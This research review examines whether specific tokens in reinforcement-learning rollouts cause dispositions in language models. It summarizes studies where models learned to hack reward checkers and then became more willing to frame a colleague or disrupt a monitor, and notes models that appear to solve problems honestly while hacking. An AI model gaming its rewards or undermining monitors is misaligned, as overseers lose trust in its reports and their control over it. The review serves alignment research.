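They told the models about the weaknesses in two ways. In one set of runs, the prompt described the hacks and asked the model not to use them. In the other, the model first trained on about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts that describe the hacks, and the prompts in reinforcement learning didn't mention them. All four models learned to hack under most settings when the prompt described the hacks. After training on the documents, only the two Olmo models did.

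The table shows the percentage of misaligned responses for the runs that used documents and in which the model learned to hack. The "Frame colleague" evaluation has the highest rate in most of these runs.

| Model and run | Overall | Frame colleague | Monitor disruption | Alignment questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 12.8 | 65 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Olmo 7B, second | 10.0 | 39 | 10 | 7.5 |
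| Olmo 32B, first | 6.3 | 25 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Olmo 32B, second | 5.7 | 15 | 15 | 1.5 |

The overall figures match an average over six evaluations, two of which scored about zero. If they were calculated this way, one evaluation accounts for more than four fifths of the overall score in the most misaligned run. The hacking was consistent across these runs, but the misalignment was not broad in most of them.

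The study's most useful control is the same reinforcement learning with the exploitable weaknesses removed. Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned than this control, so the opportunity to hack caused part of the change. The comparison is less clear for Olmo 7B, because the control also became somewhat more misaligned. These comparisons are evidence about the effect of the training run as a whole, and don't show which rollouts or tokens were responsible.

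A token-level account would have to explain how an update on a line of test-cheating code could make a model more likely to frame a colleague. Code and office correspondence share few candidate words, so the output-layer formula predicts that an update on one will have little effect on the other. The effect would have to pass through earlier layers, and scores based on the last layer alone would probably miss it.

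An account of dispositions would also have to explain the role of context. *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) summarizes work by Betley and colleagues on supervised fine-tuning, in which training on insecure code led to harmful behavior on unrelated prompts. Placing the same code in an educational setting largely prevented this. The code tokens were the same, so the difference must lie in the hidden states behind them or in the other text. A list of dangerous tokens would therefore be of little use without their contexts.

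Training outside the rollouts can also influence dispositions. Golechha and colleagues found that the invented documents alone raised misalignment in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B, before any reinforcement learning, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported no such rise. For those two models, even perfect scores for every rollout token would leave part of the final behavior unexplained. Scores from one run also may not predict another well, since two Olmo 7B runs that differ only in their random seed reached 65 and 39 percent on the same evaluation.

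One observation by Golechha and colleagues points to particular tokens. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, Olmo 32B more often reasoned as if it were solving the problem properly but then hacked. They suggest that hacks the model doesn't reason about openly may spread less to other behavior, which fits the suspicion about reasoning tokens in Azarbal and colleagues' experiment. However, the pattern doesn't hold in every model. In the runs that described the hacks in the prompt, Olmo 7B had an overall misalignment rate of 4.0 percent without the penalty and 4.3 percent with it. Masking the reasoning tokens that mention a hack, while still rewarding the hack, would test the idea directly.

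### Blocking a trait by masking tokens

Two lines of research have applied such a mask to a disposition, both outside reinforcement learning. Masud and Parvez used it to study emergent misalignment from bad medical advice. Their data has 6,849 medical questions with fluent but wrong answers of about 60 tokens each. They started with a Llama-3.1-8B model that other researchers had already made misaligned by training a LoRA adapter on such data. They scored each answer token by the signed difference in log-probability between this model and the one it was trained from, the same measure that the Qwen Pilot Team used to choose which tokens to replace in mathematics. The score locates where the model's predictions changed on the training text, and the next step tests whether training on those tokens caused the change.

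The top 5 percent of tokens accounted for 32 percent of the total positive score. Words that express confidence or play down a risk, such as "completely", "perfectly", "safe" and "just", made up 5.3 percent of the text but 12.9 percent of the score among these top tokens, most of which were not medical terms. Masud and Parvez suggest that the model learned more from the unwarranted certainty of the advice than from its false medical content.

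They then fine-tuned a smaller model on the same answers, keeping all the text but excluding 40 percent of the tokens from the loss. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses to eight non-medical questions, with 100 responses to each.

| Tokens in the loss | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All | 8.6 | 4.5 |
| Random 40% removed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
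| Highest-scoring 40% removed | 0.4 | 0.1 |

This study is the closest published match to the experiment needed to answer this report's question. It measures a disposition on unrelated prompts, varies only which tokens contribute to training, and compares the result with a random mask of equal size. In the Llama model, misaligned responses fell from 69 to 3 out of 800.

The weakness is that the mask may have prevented much of the learning altogether. High scores went mostly to tokens that the starting model found surprising (rank correlation 0.68). As with the entropy mask in mathematics, removing such tokens takes away far more of the training signal than removing random ones. Consistent with this, the masked Llama model was much worse than the fully trained one at predicting unseen bad advice (perplexity 12.5 against 6.3, where lower is better). The difference was smaller on medical terms,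 5.4 against 3.9, so the masked model did learn some of the content. But its coherence score also returned almost exactly to the untrained model's. A mask of equally surprising tokens with low scores would be a fairer comparison, and Masud and Parvez list such a control as future work.

Their account of which words matter is also less well supported than the effect of the mask. In Qwen, the excess of confident words largely disappeared after controlling for how surprising each word was. Each condition had only one training run.

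The other evidence comes from subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's output even though the text is unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues found that a student can inherit a teacher's preference from sequences of numbers, as long as both started from the same base model. To find the tokens responsible, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) marked divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. (These differ from the divergent positions discussed earlier, which compare a model before and after training.) According to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), training only on divergence tokens preserved the transfer. Masking them mostly removed it, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026).

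This is strong evidence that training on a few tokens can cause a disposition, and no one reading the text could have picked those tokens out. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* supports this by comparing each token's log-probability under prompts with and without a trait, using about 7,300 sequences for each of two traits. Five tokens per sequence accounted for 71 percent of the total difference for malicious responses and 67 percent for a preference for owls.

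It is uncertain whether the distillation findings carry over to policy-gradient training, because the training signal has a different source. In distillation, the student learns from text written by a teacher with the trait, so the trait affects which tokens appear. In RLVR, the model writes its own text and the checker has no trait to pass on. The nearest case is on-policy distillation, in which the student also writes its own text. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) used this method to pass on a preference for bears to Pythia-160M, a very small model. The preference transferred even when the loss kept only a few of the teacher's most likely tokens at each position, and the transfer was strongest with 5 to 30. Removing 43 animal names from the loss drastically reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it. These results concern which candidate tokens matter within a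 position, not which positions matter, and the teacher's probabilities carry far more information than one reward per rollout.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers another explanation, arguing that the student mainly learns a steering vector, a fixed direction added to its internal activations. This is compatible with the divergence-token explanation, because adding the same vector at every position would change the chosen token mainly where the model's top candidates were nearly tied, so a uniform internal change could show up as a few divergence tokens. However, the study found subliminal learning only under low-rank training, so the result may not carry over to training all the weights, which is common in reinforcement learning.

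### Features and circuits inside the model

If a disposition corresponds to one internal direction, researchers could look for it there instead of in the text. The closest study of reinforcement learning concerns tool use, in which a model writes structured commands for other programs. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare et al., presented at ICML 2026) compares Qwen2.5-3B before and after reinforcement learning for tool use. It uses a crosscoder, which learns features from which it can reconstruct the activations of both models. This crosscoder reserves some features for one model, so whatever reinforcement learning added should collect in those reserved for the trained model.

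Researchers trained 48 crosscoders with different settings. Replacing the model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised the rate of correct tool calls by 31.1 ± 9.7 percentage points in the trained model and 6.8 ± 5.0 points in the base model. They conclude that a compact set of features controls the behavior. The trained model's gain is surprisingly large, because a perfect reconstruction would change nothing. The reconstruction must have altered the activations in a way that helps tool calls, so the gain isn't simply a measure of what reinforcement learning had stored there. The base model's gain comes from tool-related signals that leaked into the shared part of the crosscoder, which suggests that it doesn't fully separate old features from new ones.

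Tool use is also closer to a skill than to a disposition such as flattery. Still, the method could help with attribution. If one feature controlled special-casing, its activity on each training rollout would show which tokens involve it, and the gradient of that activity could replace $\nabla f$ in the token score. The resulting scores would give a hypothesis about which tokens caused the change during training, and masking could test it.

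A study of circuits found the opposite of localization. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, treated a model as a network whose parts pass signals along edges. They estimated how much the loss would change without each edge, using

$$I = -\langle \nabla_H \mathcal{L},\ O \rangle,$$

where $O$ is the signal that one part sends and $H$ is the hidden state that receives it. They compared models before and after the reinforcement-learning stage, on mathematics problems that both versions solved with answers of similar length.

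In most settings, the edges became more active after GRPO and PPO, and their importance spread more evenly. In one setting on the MATH test, DeepSeekMath's average edge activity rose by 19 percent, and kurtosis, which measures how far a few edges dominate, fell from 357 to 223. DPO had weaker and less consistent effects. Policy-gradient training may therefore spread a skill over more of the network even when the resulting text changes at few positions. But each model processed its own answers, so some of the difference could come from the text rather than the network. The researchers originally suggested that the changes might explain why reinforcement learning generalizes well, but they limited this to mathematical generalization in the ICLR 2026 version. They did not measure a disposition in either version.

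### No token-masked RL run on a disposition

No published experiment appears to mask selected tokens in policy-gradient training and then measure refusal, sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user) or reward hacking. The closest studies each lack one part of this design.

| Study | Behavior | Training | What the researchers varied | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Accuracy in mathematics | Policy gradient | Tokens in the update | Training cause |
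| Masud and Parvez | Emergent misalignment | Supervised fine-tuning | Tokens in the loss | Training cause |
| Schrodi and colleagues | Hidden preferences | Distillation | Tokens in the loss | Training cause |
| Azarbal and colleagues | Reward hacking | Supervised fine-tuning | Episodes and prompts | Training cause |
| *Countdown-Code* | Reward hacking | Fine-tuning, then policy gradient | Episodes in the fine-tuning data | Training cause |
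| Golechha and colleagues | Emergent misalignment | Policy gradient | Whether hacks could succeed | Training cause |
| Lin and colleagues | Assistant style and refusal | Fine-tuning, in one case with RLHF | Nothing (comparison only) | Place of change |
| Qi and colleagues | Refusal | Fine-tuning and preference-based training | Nothing (comparison only) | Place of change |

Reinforcement-learning studies of these dispositions intervene during training, but on rewards or whole rollouts. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives a coding model write access to the program that evaluates it, then reduces the advantage of rollouts that hack. This substantially reduced hacking and restored coding performance in Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Scaling down the advantage of high-reward hacks worked better than subtracting a fixed amount. In *Countdown-Code*, a flat penalty on detected hacks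 also reduced hacking outside the training task. As the penalty increased, the hacking rate fell from 38 to 15 percent on one programming benchmark and from 14 to 3 percent on another.

For sycophancy, *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) splits the reward into components. If a single score rates a flattering answer and an honest one about equally, both have an advantage near zero and the model learns little from the contrast. Scoring the components separately makes the totals differ, so each rollout's reward is more informative, but all the tokens in a rollout still share the same reward.

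*Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) gives a practical reason to keep the rollout whole. Software for training agents often cuts a long rollout into several training samples, 2.41 on average in this case. Suppose a successful rollout with reward 1 becomes one sample, and a failed rollout with reward 0 becomes three. The average reward is 0.5 over rollouts but 0.25 over samples, so the way the software cut the text raises the successful rollout's advantage from 0.5 to 0.75 (before dividing by the standard deviation). The system therefore computes advantages over whole rollouts, which the paper presents as a way to prevent reward hacking.

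Some studies of sycophancy examine tokens or training data, but not in the way this question requires. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) measures which words in a prompt make an already trained model give in to a claim of authority. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) looks for causes in training, but at the level of whole datasets. It finds an internal direction for sycophancy from pairs of answers that differ only in their last token, checks that adding this direction changes the model's behavior, and measures how strongly each training dataset aligns with it. Strong alignment suggests that a dataset contributed, but only retraining without it would confirm this.

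Masking may not work as well in policy-gradient training as it did for Masud and Parvez. In supervised fine-tuning, the text is fixed and every token in the loss becomes more likely. In GRPO, the model keeps generating new rollouts, and masking some tokens of the successful hacks would not remove the updates at the hacks' other tokens or the penalties on failed honest attempts. A mask that blocks a disposition in fixed data might only delay it in GRPO if training still rewards the behavior.
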